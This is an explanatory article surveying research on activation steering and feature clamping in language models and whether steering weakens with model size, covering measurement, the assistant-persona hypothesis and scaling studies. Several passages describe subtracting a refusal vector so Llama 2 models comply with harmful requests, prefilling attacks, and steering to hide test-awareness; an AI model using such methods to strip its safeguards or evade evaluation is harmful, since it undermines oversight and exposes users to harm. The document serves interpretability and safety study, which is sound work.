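# Whether activation steering works less well in larger language models

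## How steering and feature clamping work and how their effect is measured

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each word, while it runs. The trained weights stay the same. Researchers have used steering to make models more or less likely to refuse a request, flatter the user or bring up a chosen subject. They also use it to test what produces a behaviour. If altering an internal pattern changes the behaviour, the pattern probably helps produce it.

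Researchers disagree about whether activation steering works less well in larger models. Some studies report a decline. One proposed reason is that larger models settle more firmly on the helpful, honest and harmless assistant that their developers trained them to be. Other proposed reasons involve different things that change with size, and some researchers think the decline results from the way people measure steering. A good part of the disagreement comes from details such as how long the added vector is and what counts as an effect.

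### The residual stream and the steering vector

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each token position it keeps a vector, a list of several thousand numbers called the residual stream. This vector starts as little more than an encoding of the token. Each layer in turn computes something from it and adds the result back. A layer consists of attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a multi-layer perceptron, which works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

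Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is a sum. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, expresses this sum as the starting vector plus everything that attention and the perceptrons have contributed up to that layer. Steering adds one more term, which becomes part of the input to every later layer. Later layers can also add vectors in the opposite direction, so the steering vector may not reach the output at full size.

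The standard method for choosing the vector is contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues developed on Meta's Llama 2 models (*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, 2023). They began with multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows the behaviour and the other shows its opposite. One question, for corrigibility (the willingness to accept correction), asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, with (A) for yes and (B) for no. The researchers made two copies of each question, one ending in the letter that matches the behaviour and the other ending in the opposite letter. They ran the model on both copies and recorded the residual stream at that final letter, at a given layer.

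The last token is the natural place to look because attention has by then had the chance to carry information there from the whole of the preceding text, as *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) explains. Subtracting one recording from the other cancels most of what the two prompts share. A single pair leaves plenty of noise (the difference between the letters A and B, for a start), so Panickssery and colleagues averaged over hundreds of pairs:

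d = average of [h(question + matching answer) − h(question + opposite answer)]

The result d is the steering vector. To use it, they added a multiple of it to the residual stream at one layer, at every token position after the user's prompt:

h′ = h + αd

Here h is the residual stream before the intervention, h′ is the stream after it, and α is the steering strength. A negative α steers the model away from the behaviour. The best layer, found by testing all of them, was layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model and usually layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model.

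The effects were sizeable but uneven. In the 13-billion-parameter chat model, Panickssery and colleagues measured the average probability of the answer that matched the behaviour, over 50 held-out questions. For corrigibility, it rose from 0.57 to 0.83 with α at 1 and fell to 0.45 with α at −1. For survival instinct, it rose from 0.35 to 0.63. Adding the sycophancy vector, however, lowered it slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60, instead of raising it. Effects also vary considerably between prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reviews evidence that a vector with a positive average effect can have no effect on some inputs and the opposite effect on others.

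### Two ways to state the strength

The strength of steering depends on the length of the added vector, αd, relative to the length of the residual stream, because a layer rescales the stream to a standard size before processing it. The length of d varies with the model, the layer and the prompts used to compute it, so the same α can have different effects. Adding a vector of length 10 changes a stream of length 50 much more than a stream of length 200.

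Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, therefore state the strength as a fraction:

h′ = h + c‖h‖d̂

The researcher adds the vector c‖h‖d̂ to the residual stream, where ‖h‖ is the length of the stream and d̂ is the steering vector rescaled to length one. When c is 0.2, the added vector is one fifth as long as the stream in any model. Many published experiments instead use raw coefficients, which are not scaled by ‖h‖ and can create or hide a trend with model size. Each reported steering effect applies to one operating point, which is a combination of a layer and a strength.

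### Sparse autoencoders and feature clamping

Contrastive activation addition requires someone to think of a behaviour and write examples of it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that learns to break a model's activations into a very large number of features without being given a list of concepts to look for. People then work out what a feature stands for, mostly by reading the texts on which it is most active.

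An SAE has two halves. The encoder assigns each feature i an activation fᵢ, which is zero or positive. The decoder gives each feature a direction dᵢ and tries to rebuild the original vector as a weighted sum:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant vector. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises feature activity, so only a few features end up active at once. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a chat model made by Anthropic. Their largest had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which is good enough to be useful and still leaves a lot out.

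Feature clamping means holding one feature at a chosen value while the model generates text. Templeton and colleagues did this by splitting the residual stream into the SAE's reconstruction and the leftover error, changing the one feature inside the reconstruction, and putting the error back untouched. Suppose the feature's present value is f and the researcher imposes the value a. All the other features and the error are the same before and after, so they cancel, and the whole procedure comes down to

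h′ = h + (a − f)d

with d now the feature's decoder direction. This looks much like adding a steering vector, and when the feature is inactive (f = 0) it is exactly that. The difference shows when the feature is already active. Plain addition applies the same push however much of the behaviour is already there, a limitation that *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies in contrastive activation addition. Clamping tops the feature up to a and no further, and lowers it if it stands above a. If the layers before the intervention change how active the feature is, the clamp cancels the change. It has no such hold over the layers that come after.

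The distinction may not matter much in practice. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, includes a variant that raises the feature only when it is too low. This variant did not significantly change how well SAE steering performed.

The best-known case of clamping is Golden Gate Claude. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. In May 2024, Anthropic turned that feature up and made the modified model available on its public website for 24 hours. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that when asked how to spend ten dollars, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Its love stories were about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. When the programmer Simon Willison asked for names for a pet pelican, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate" (Willison 2024, *Golden Gate Claude*).

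In the experiments behind the demonstration, Templeton and colleagues clamped the bridge feature at ten times the highest value they had seen it take in ordinary text, and the model described itself as the bridge. They generally had to go beyond a feature's natural range to get interesting results. They guessed that this was because a feature normally fires alongside several related ones, so clamping it alone has to make up for their absence. Golden Gate Claude shows that a single direction can dominate the replies of a commercial chat model, but not how steering changes with model size, because it was one model and Anthropic did not publish its size.

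### The dose-response curve

Steering has almost no visible effect at very low strengths. As the strength increases, the target behaviour becomes more frequent, peaks and then declines as the text degenerates. Clamping follows the same pattern. When Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature to around a hundred times its natural maximum, the model produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

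Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derived this shape mathematically for a much simplified transformer in which each concept is a group of tokens. As the strength increases, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then drops. Tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than tokens inside it, so over some range of strengths the target tokens become more likely while the others become less likely. At even higher strengths, the probability concentrates on the few tokens that the steering vector favours most. They acknowledge that their assumptions are unrealistic (a real context can contain several concepts at once), but they tested their predictions on eleven real language models and found the same rise and fall.

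The range of strengths over which steering increases a behaviour differs between real models. Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, steered the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 with vectors for personality traits, political bias and safety-relevant behaviours such as power-seeking. They counted how often the model chose the answer that matched the behaviour. The count went up for strengths between 0 and 2 in the smaller model and between 0 and 6 in the larger one. Both reached the same peak, and the larger model's curve looked like the smaller model's stretched along the strength axis.

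At a strength of 1, the larger model would probably have seemed harder to steer than the smaller one, but at a strength of 4 it would have seemed easier. These strengths were raw coefficients, so the difference between the models may partly reflect the lengths of their steering vectors and residual streams.

### Four measures that can disagree

One measure of steering is how far it moves the log-odds of a behaviour. If the behaviour has probability p, its log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero when p is 50%, negative below that and positive above. When a test has two fixed answers, researchers often compare the probabilities of those two answers directly, which is nearly equivalent.

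Log-odds are useful here because steering affects them in a simple way. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would make statements typical of, for instance, a psychopath or a narcissist, while varying the steering strength and the number of examples in the prompt. A mathematical model in which steering adds to the log-odds in proportion to its strength predicted the held-out results with a correlation of 0.98.

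The second measure is the change in how often the behaviour occurs, in percentage points, which is what most users would care about. Frequency is an S-shaped function of the log-odds, steep near 50% and almost flat near 0% and 100%, so the same shift in log-odds can change the frequency a great deal or hardly at all. This explains some of the apparent lack of effect at low strengths, because a behaviour that starts out very rare needs a large shift in log-odds before it shows up in a sample of outputs.

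A hypothetical example shows how the ranking of two models can reverse. Before steering, the smaller model, A, shows a behaviour 50% of the time, and the larger model, B, shows it 2% of the time.

| | Frequency before | Frequency after | Change in frequency | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (smaller) | 50% | 73% | +23 points | +1.0 |
| Model B (larger) | 2% | 13% | +11 points | +2.0 |

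Steering works about half as well in the larger model when measured by the change in frequency, but twice as well when measured by the change in log-odds. Both measures correctly describe the same outputs, and they differ only because the two models started from different baselines.

The remaining two measures use the whole dose-response curve. The best effect at any strength is the curve's peak, found by trying a range of strengths and preferably layers. It avoids testing every model at the same arbitrary setting. The width of the usable window is the range of strengths at which the target behaviour appears and the output is still coherent. On Hao and colleagues' figures, the two Llama models tie on best effect, but the larger one's window is about three times as wide in raw units. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) uses a related measure, the smallest coefficient that produces a fixed change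 in behaviour. This locates only the lower edge of the window, so a model that needs stronger steering would look harder to steer even if it also stayed coherent at far higher strengths.

Measuring the window requires judging coherence separately, because log-odds can still favour the concept at strengths well beyond the point where the text becomes incoherent. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly models of 7 and 9 billion parameters preferred an answer expressing the concept over one expressing its opposite, and how likely the models were to produce either answer rather than garbled or irrelevant text. Preference rose linearly with steering strength at first, then levelled off. The probability of producing either answer was highest near zero strength and fell as steering grew stronger in either direction. At high strength, a model can therefore strongly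 prefer one answer over the other while being very unlikely to produce either.

Studies account for coherence in different ways. Hao and colleagues had a language model grade each open-ended answer for behaviour and for coherence, and multiplied the two scores. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the behaviour from 1 to 10 and used only steering strengths at which the text still read well. A multiple-choice test that only compares the letters A and B cannot detect incoherent prose.

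### What "larger" means, and which version of the model

A model's size usually means its number of parameters, the weights that training adjusts. Larger models generally have more layers and a wider residual stream. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers, while Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and a stream of 8,192. An intervention at a given layer therefore passes through many more later layers in the larger model. Layer numbers also don't carry over between models. Hao and colleagues got their best results at layer 15 of the smaller model, nearly halfway through its layers, and layer 29 of the larger, a little over a third of the way through.

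Models of different sizes may also differ in the amount and kind of training data, because developers seldom train a set of models that are identical except for size. Wu and colleagues make this point about their own results on Qwen3, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The sizes are separate training runs, possibly with different data and training methods, so a trend across them can't isolate the effect of parameter count. Their full set of 17 models mixes five developers and different stages of training, and they ran the largest models at reduced numerical precision to fit them into memory. They repeated one 32-billion-parameter test at two precisions and got similar effects, so the difference in precision probably matters little. Each model also needs its own steering vector, so a weak effect may only mean that the method used to find the vector produced a poor one.

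A base model has only been pretrained, which means it has learned to predict the next token in a vast body of text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that has been trained further to act as an assistant, using examples of good answers and often human judgements of which of two answers is better. Developers commonly describe the aim of this second stage as making the model "helpful, honest, and harmless", a phrase that Panickssery and colleagues take from a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues. The assistant persona is the character that this training produces, and a chat model plays it unless something shifts it away from that role.

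Claude 3 Sonnet, the Llama 3 models that Hao and colleagues steered, and most of the Llama 2 models in Panickssery and colleagues' experiments were instruction-tuned. The Qwen3 models in Wu and colleagues' study were base models. Instruction tuning makes some behaviours, such as agreeing with a psychopath's opinions, rare before anyone applies a steering vector. Model B's 2% in the invented example could therefore be entirely due to instruction tuning rather than size. Developers may also put different amounts of effort into tuning their small and large models, in which case the chat models being compared differ in the firmness of their persona as well as in parameter count.

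## The view that a settled assistant persona makes larger models harder to steer

According to the persona hypothesis, larger chat models are harder to steer because they stay more firmly in the role of the assistant. The argument has four steps:

1. Training gives a chat model a default character, the assistant persona.
2. Larger models hold this character more firmly than smaller ones.
3. When steering pushes the activations away from the character, later layers or later tokens pull them back.
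4. A push of a given size therefore changes a larger model's behaviour less.

No single source contains the whole argument. Researchers have proposed each step, or something close to it, but mostly while studying other questions. Those who come closest to concluding that larger models are harder to steer give explanations that don't involve a persona.

### Where the steps come from

The part of this view with the most evidence is that models have a default character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a model learns during pretraining to simulate the people and characters in its training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this character in the activations of three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They had each model play 275 roles,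 from consultant to ghost, and averaged its activations in each role. The roles differed most along a direction that ran from fantastical characters to assistant-like ones, and the models' default behaviour lay almost at the assistant end. Steering away from that end made the models more likely to identify as something other than an assistant.

There is much less evidence that the assistant character is more firmly settled in larger models. Marks and colleagues discuss treating each training example as evidence about the Assistant's character. If larger models learn more from each example, training could settle the character more firmly in them, but Marks and colleagues don't draw that conclusion, and they list the effect of model size as a topic they would like to see studied. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant region, and they compared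 too few models to find a trend with size.

The closest thing to a measurement of a settled persona is research on models' preferences. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that larger models choose between outcomes more decisively and consistently, but *Incoherent Values?* (2026) finds no such trend across 16 models. There is also an argument that the assistant persona is too vague to stabilise a model's behaviour. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises the blogger nostalgebraist's view that developers never defined the assistant coherently, so models fill the gaps with whatever patterns are in their training data.

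Experiments directly support the idea that later layers pull activations back, though they did not involve the assistant persona. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) took activations from ordinary text and traced circles through them. They passed every point on a circle through several layers and measured how far apart neighbouring points ended up. The layers squeezed points together near a real activation, and usually spread them apart somewhere between two real activations. They describe the space as a cluster of basins separated by ridges, and think that steering works by moving an activation from one basin into another. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, moving the activation at a single token into the refusal basin was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request.

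A push that stops short of the ridge would then mostly disappear, as the persona hypothesis predicts. But the basins Finlayson and colleagues found surround natural activations of every kind, including those for refusal and compliance, so the layers may be correcting towards ordinary coherent text instead of towards the assistant. The English basin was much wider than the Chinese or Greek one, which suggests how a default could have an advantage. If the assistant had a similarly wide basin, and it widened with model size, a fixed push would move activations out of it less often in larger models. All four of their models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the experiments can't show whether the basin widens with size.

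*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes stable regions, where small changes to the activations barely affect the output, and reports that the boundaries between them become sharper as models grow. Sharper boundaries aren't necessarily further away, but they could mean that a larger model barely responds to weak steering and then changes abruptly as the steering gets stronger.

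McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) report in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* that Llama 3.3 70B sometimes interrupts itself partway through a response and returns to the question while the steering is still on. They can't tell whether the model's size is the reason, but they warn on their project page that steering-based safety techniques "may become less effective as models scale".

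The blog post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* comes closest to making the whole argument. Its author expects more capable models to resist steering more, until a push strong enough to work also makes the output incoherent. In the author's experiment on Google's Gemma 3, the range of usable steering strengths was narrower in larger versions. But the experiment steered the models towards false answers, and in the comments the author attributes the result mostly to larger models storing facts more redundantly. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* suggests that larger models "drown out" the steering vector because more processing follows it. That explanation doesn't depend on a persona either, since additional layers could dilute any vector.

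### Learned from text or installed afterwards

Calling the assistant a "pretrained persona" can mean two things. The model may have learned the character from pretraining text, which includes helpful experts, customer-service agents and now many transcripts of earlier chatbots. Or post-training may have created the character, with pretraining supplying little more than the language. The two readings lead to different predictions about base models.

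Much of the evidence suggests that the assistant persona originates in pretraining. Lu and colleagues put the same role-playing text through the base version of Gemma 2 27B and found nearly the same main directions as in the chat version. In base models, the Assistant Axis mostly promotes helpful human types such as consultants and coaches. *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models* describes a steering vector that made Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, end its turns properly and consistently refer to itself as an AI assistant. The base model must already have had most of what it needed to behave like an assistant.

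That doesn't mean it plays the part by default. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across everything one speaker writes. It sets out the view that post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of many such speakers. If so, the fragments come from pretraining, and post-training makes one combination of them the default.

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues tested how pretraining and post-training affect steering. They saved steering vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 points during the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B, an open model. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Vectors from the base model still worked on the finished chat model, so post-training had not replaced those directions.

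Post-training did change the size of the vectors' effects. The researchers applied the same vectors to the base model and to versions from successive stages of post-training, setting the strength as a fraction of the residual stream's length. Training on example answers reduced the effect only for impoliteness. The effects of the evil and sycophantic vectors fell at the next stage, direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to prefer one answer in each pair over the other.

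This is good evidence that post-training can make a model harder to steer away from the assistant, because the size of the model stayed the same throughout. It doesn't show whether the effect grows with size. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also measured the effect of steering as the change in a trait score on a scale of 0 to 100, so it may have fallen because preference training made the traits less likely to begin with, or because it made the model respond less to the vector.

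### A formula for steering and context

The belief-dynamics model of Bigelow and colleagues keeps those two causes apart. It treats a language model's behaviour as the result of a belief about which concept applies, for example that the speaker is a psychopath. Steering changes the prior, which is how probable the concept is before any examples. Each example of the behaviour in the prompt then adds evidence:

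log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the log-odds with no steering and no examples, m is the steering strength, and a is the shift in log-odds for each unit of strength. N is the number of examples in the prompt. The parameters γ and α set how quickly evidence builds up (α is an exponent here and no longer the steering strength). Evidence builds up more slowly than N, so the hundredth example adds less than the first.

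The probability of the behaviour follows directly:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·m + b + γN^(1−α)))

Plotted against N^(1−α), this is an S-shaped curve. Steering towards the behaviour slides the curve to the left, so the model needs fewer examples before it switches. The switch comes at log-odds of zero, or 50%:

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

Suppose b is −6, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. Without steering, the model needs 36 examples to reach 50%. Steering that adds 4 to the log-odds reduces the gap from 6 to 2, so the model needs only 4 examples.

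The steering term is linear because Bigelow and colleagues assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that later computation measures how far the activations extend along it. Adding m copies of the concept's vector d raises that measurement by m‖d‖², where ‖d‖ is the length of d. In practice the steering vector only approximates d, so they estimate the slope from data. The slope is not adjusted for the vector's length, so a smaller slope in a larger language model could simply reflect a shorter vector.

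They fitted the four parameters separately for each model and trait. For Llama 3.1 8B, the traits were psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism and two forms of nihilism. Each fit used 29 steering strengths and 25 prompt lengths, from 0 to 128 examples, and they averaged each data point over 100 random prompts. They then left out a few neighbouring strengths at a time and predicted the probabilities at those strengths from the remaining data. The correlation between predicted and observed probabilities was 0.98 for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B.

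Those correlations slightly overstate how well the formula predicts, because the models show the behaviour nearly 100% of the time once they have seen enough examples, and a long plateau is easy to predict. Predicting where each model switches is harder, and there the correlations were 0.97 for Llama and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen. The formula also doesn't hold at large strengths, where the effect of steering breaks down and the answers return to chance. Steering had no clear effect in phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that their vectors may have missed the concept, or that the model may not represent it linearly.

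They also fitted the formula to Llama 3.1 70B, again with a correlation of 0.98. They don't report the fitted a and b for either Llama model, so we can't check whether the larger one has a lower starting point or a smaller slope. They say that the 70B model learned from examples substantially faster and began to match the persona after only a few. By the formula for N*, an early switch without steering means that −b is small compared with γ (if α is about the same). The larger model either started closer to the unwanted behaviour, contrary to the persona hypothesis, or gained more evidence from each example, in which case it could still have started lower.

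### A lower starting point or a smaller shift

The persona hypothesis could mean two things in terms of the formula, and they are easy to confuse. A firmer persona could lower b, making un-assistant-like behaviour less likely before any steering, or it could reduce a, so that each unit of steering moves the log-odds less.

If a steering vector adds 4 to the log-odds of a behaviour, a model that starts at −2 goes from showing it 12% of the time to 88%, while a model that starts at −6 goes from 0.2% to 12%. The behaviour remains uncommon in the second model even though the vector shifts the log-odds equally in both. The table adds a model that starts at −2 but whose log-odds move only half as far for each unit of steering strength.

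| Hypothetical model | Starting log-odds (b) | Shift per unit (a) | No steering | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | −2 | 4 | 12% | 88% | 99.8% |
| Large model, lower starting point | −6 | 4 | 0.2% | 12% | 88% |
| Large model, smaller shift | −2 | 2 | 12% | 50% | 88% |

The two large models are indistinguishable at strength 2, so results from that setting alone couldn't show which version of the hypothesis was right. The models differ in their unsteered frequencies and their log-odds shifts.

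Steering itself has become weaker only if it produces a smaller shift. A model with a lower starting point needs stronger steering to reach the same level, and it will reach that level if the text stays coherent. But if the low-starting model in the table became incoherent just above strength 1.5, the behaviour would never get past 50%, and the model would look unsteerable even though its slope was normal.

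The two versions also depend on different parts of the argument. Pull-back produces a smaller shift, because if later layers cancel half of every push, the slope is half what it would have been. A lower starting point can occur without pull-back if the model is more confident about who is speaking.

Basins would instead produce little response until the activation crosses a ridge, then a jump. The smooth curves in Bigelow and colleagues' data don't rule this out, because each data point averages 100 prompts. If each prompt had a different threshold, the average could still rise smoothly.

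### What each version predicts for different targets

If the assistant persona is the cause, the difficulty of steering should depend on how the target behaviour relates to that persona. The table shows the expected trend as models grow, with steering strength measured relative to the norm of the residual stream.

| Target of steering | If the starting point is lower | If the shift is smaller |
|---|---|---|
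| Opposes the persona, such as cruelty | Rarer before steering, with the same log-odds shift | A smaller log-odds shift |
| Matches the persona, such as politeness | More common before steering, with the same log-odds shift | No reduction in the shift |
| Unrelated to the persona | No trend | No trend |

Results are easy to misread when steering targets a trait the assistant persona already has, because a trait that appears in nearly 100% of answers can hardly become more frequent. A study that counted polite answers would report that steering had failed, even though a model that starts out more polite needs less steering to reach any given level of politeness.

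Bigelow and colleagues steered models towards traits that models readily claim, such as an interest in science or music. The models remained steerable, and their response to steering had roughly the same shape, although the correlation between predicted and actual results fell to 0.87. This fits the idea that traits differ in their starting points, but the experiment compared traits, not models of different sizes.

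In their experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, weak steering towards narcissism had less effect than weak steering towards the other four traits. It also took more examples to bring narcissism out, and stronger steering to break down the model's behaviour. Post-training tends to suppress all five traits, so opposition from the persona doesn't obviously explain the difference. They suggest that the model has a weaker signal for narcissism. Likewise, in any comparison between a small and a large model, a smaller steering effect could reflect a weaker signal rather than a more resistant persona.

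Steering models both away from the assistant persona and towards it gives a sharper test. If models are pulled towards the persona, a vector that leads away from it should be weakened, but the reverse of that vector should not. This difference should grow with model size. A general tendency to correct unusual activations would weaken both vectors, as well as vectors for unrelated targets. An equally large decline for cruelty, politeness and neutral subjects would therefore count against the persona as the cause.

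Steering targets unrelated to the assistant persona are hard to find. McKenzie and colleagues steered models towards random subjects, such as cookery during a question about tidying closets. A settled persona would make the model resist this steering, even though cookery has nothing to do with the assistant's values, because wandering off the question is unhelpful. A better neutral target is a choice that doesn't affect the quality of the answer, such as whether the model uses Paris or Rome as its example of a capital city.

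False answers conflict with what a model knows as well as with the persona's honesty, and larger models know more. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that larger models held on to correct answers better when the user expressed a wrong opinion. Either firmer honesty or better knowledge would produce that result, so if larger models are harder to steer towards falsehoods, that is little evidence of a more settled persona.

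A harmful character may also behave differently from other opposing targets. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) proposes that the assistant is one of several stable regions in the space of personas, and that an "evil" character is another. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code can bring out the evil character across unrelated subjects. Steering toward it might meet resistance at first and then none, because a model that has crossed into the evil region would settle there instead of returning to the assistant.

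### What to expect of base models

If post-training installs the persona, the persona can't explain why larger base models would be harder to steer. Other things being equal, large base models should be as easy to steer as small ones, and a gap should appear only after instruction tuning. If models learn the persona from pretraining text, a large base model could also be harder to steer, but only when it writes as an assistant, as in a dialogue between a user and a helpful AI, and not when it continues a novel.

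The same reasoning applies to chat models used without their usual format. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the markers that normally set off a user's message. The model continued the line as though it were part of a programming notebook file instead of writing a poem. If the assistant persona is largely absent from such text, a large chat model should be easier to steer without the chat format.

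Removing the format may not remove the persona completely, though. In another of their tests, a user's message proposed a harmless task if a coin came up heads and a harmful one if tails, and stopped just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Its base model showed no such preference, so the Assistant's preferences had affected text written in the user's voice.

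### Why the text so far can help either side

Once a steered model has written a cruel sentence, that sentence becomes part of the context for what it writes next and makes it more likely that the speaker is cruel. Marks and colleagues use this to explain why some attacks on chat models only need to force the opening words of a reply. If the reply begins by agreeing to a harmful request, the most plausible continuation carries it out.

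But the context also contains evidence for the assistant, including the user's question, any instructions from the developer and earlier replies written without steering. Bigelow and colleagues used only examples that showed the target behaviour, but their derivation counts examples on both sides. If K of the N examples show the behaviour and the rest show its opposite, the evidence term becomes

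γN^(−α) × [K − (N − K)]

which reduces to γN^(1−α) when all of them show it. Take a model that steering has brought to log-odds of −2, or 12%, and let γ be 1 and α be 0.5 again. Sixteen examples of the behaviour add 4 and take it to 88%. If only four of the sixteen show the behaviour, the context subtracts 2 and the probability drops to about 2%. The steering is the same in both cases.

Applying this to open-ended text is speculative, because the experiments used yes-or-no answers and a sentence is not a labelled example. Long conversations do suggest that context can move a model toward or away from the assistant persona. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) assigned characters to seven models and ran conversations of more than 100 rounds. The characters faded and the replies came to resemble those of a model with no assigned character, especially when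 the user had a task to get done. If in-character replies simply added up as evidence for the character, it should have grown stronger, unless each new task is strong evidence that an assistant is speaking. Lu and colleagues saw models drift away from the assistant when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed the model to reflect on its own workings.

If larger models generally learn more from context, as Llama 3.1 70B appeared to, the preceding text would influence them more, whether it favours the assistant persona or the steered concept. A large model could be harder to steer at its first word, because the prompt clearly calls for an assistant, but easier a paragraph later if the steered concept has appeared in its answer. It could instead become harder to steer as it writes, if it returns to the question early and so adds evidence that it is the assistant. A test that measures the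 probability of a single answer token can't detect either change, so short and long answers could show different trends with model size even with the same vector, layer and strength.

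## Studies that found weaker steering in larger models, and their other explanations

Four studies report that larger models are harder to steer. The behaviors they targeted were refusing harmful requests, giving a false answer, drawing on English to answer questions in other languages, and writing toxic or made-up text. None was designed to test the assistant persona.

### Refusal in Llama 2

Wu and colleagues describe *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* as the only systematic study of steering across model sizes. Its researchers tested contrastive activation addition on the chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using questions with two possible answers. One question asks for help stealing money, and the model chooses between declining and offering tips. The researchers computed a refusal vector for each layer,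 then added or subtracted it at every token position, one layer at a time. Each time, they recorded how much the probability of the refusing answer changed.

Steering worked best about 40% of the way through the layers, and the peak effect was smaller in the larger models. The researchers summarised the decline with a curve:

y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)

Here y is the peak effect and x is the number of parameters in billions. The curve gives about 0.21 at 7 billion parameters, 0.09 at 13 billion and 0.08 at 70 billion.

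The formula makes the result look more regular than it is. A curve with three adjustable numbers can pass through almost any three points that fall and then level off, so the fit doesn't test the formula. The formula also can't hold for small models, because below about 2.3 billion parameters it predicts a change of more than 100 percentage points. About nine tenths of the fall occurs between 7 and 13 billion parameters. Beyond 13 billion, making the model five times larger had hardly any effect, and the formula predicts no further decline at any size.

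The researchers also tried only one strength in each direction, and they list scaling up the vector among the experiments to do next. They set the vector's length to match the average difference between the paired activations, not the length of the residual stream, so the vector may have been shorter relative to the residual stream in the larger models. Testing a single strength can't show whether steering has a weaker peak effect in larger models or peaks at a higher strength. Hao and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the Llama 2 study, found the latter in two sizes of Llama 3.

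At all three sizes, subtracting the vector had a larger effect than adding it, so it was easier to make the models comply with harmful requests than to make them refuse more. The researchers think this comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, the part of post-training that uses human judgements of answers. That training may have already pushed the models close to maximum refusal, leaving more "space" to move the other way. The researchers say they would need to test more behaviours to support this.

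The asymmetry is hard to reconcile with the version of the persona hypothesis in which the model pulls its activations back towards the assistant. Refusing to help with theft is part of the assistant's character, so the pull should have weakened steering towards compliance. It could still have had that effect if the models were already refusing nearly every request, because steering towards refusal would then have had little room to increase refusals.

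### False answers in Gemma 3

Some researchers use steering to stop a model from noticing that it is being tested, which amounts to making it believe something false. The 2026 blog post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* raises the worry that this might stop working. Its author had Claude, Anthropic's model, test how easily steering could make Google's Gemma 3 models give a wrong answer to a factual question.

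The question was what type of bird a caracara is (it is a falcon). To make the vector, Claude subtracted the activation at the word "hawk" from the activation at "owl" in the same sentence about the caracara. It then steered each model at a range of strengths, counted the answers that contained "owl", and gave the steered models five simple Python problems. The usable window was the range of strengths at which a model's answers contained "owl" and the model could still write code.

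This window shrank as the models grew, and the larger models had none because they became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. The author then tried two more questions on the three smaller models, using vectors built from Sydney and Canberra for one and from Venus and Mercury for the other. The window again shrank as model size increased.

Because the author tried many strengths, this experiment avoids the main weakness of the Llama 2 study, but it has others. Each vector came from a single pair of words, whereas Panickssery and colleagues averaged over hundreds of pairs, so it was probably noisy. With only five coding problems, the capability score moves in steps of 20 percentage points. The first vector was built from "owl" and "hawk", so it never pushed directly against the correct answer, "falcon", which larger models are presumably more likely to know. The window also shrank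 for the other two vectors, which did include the correct answer, so this flaw can't be the whole explanation.

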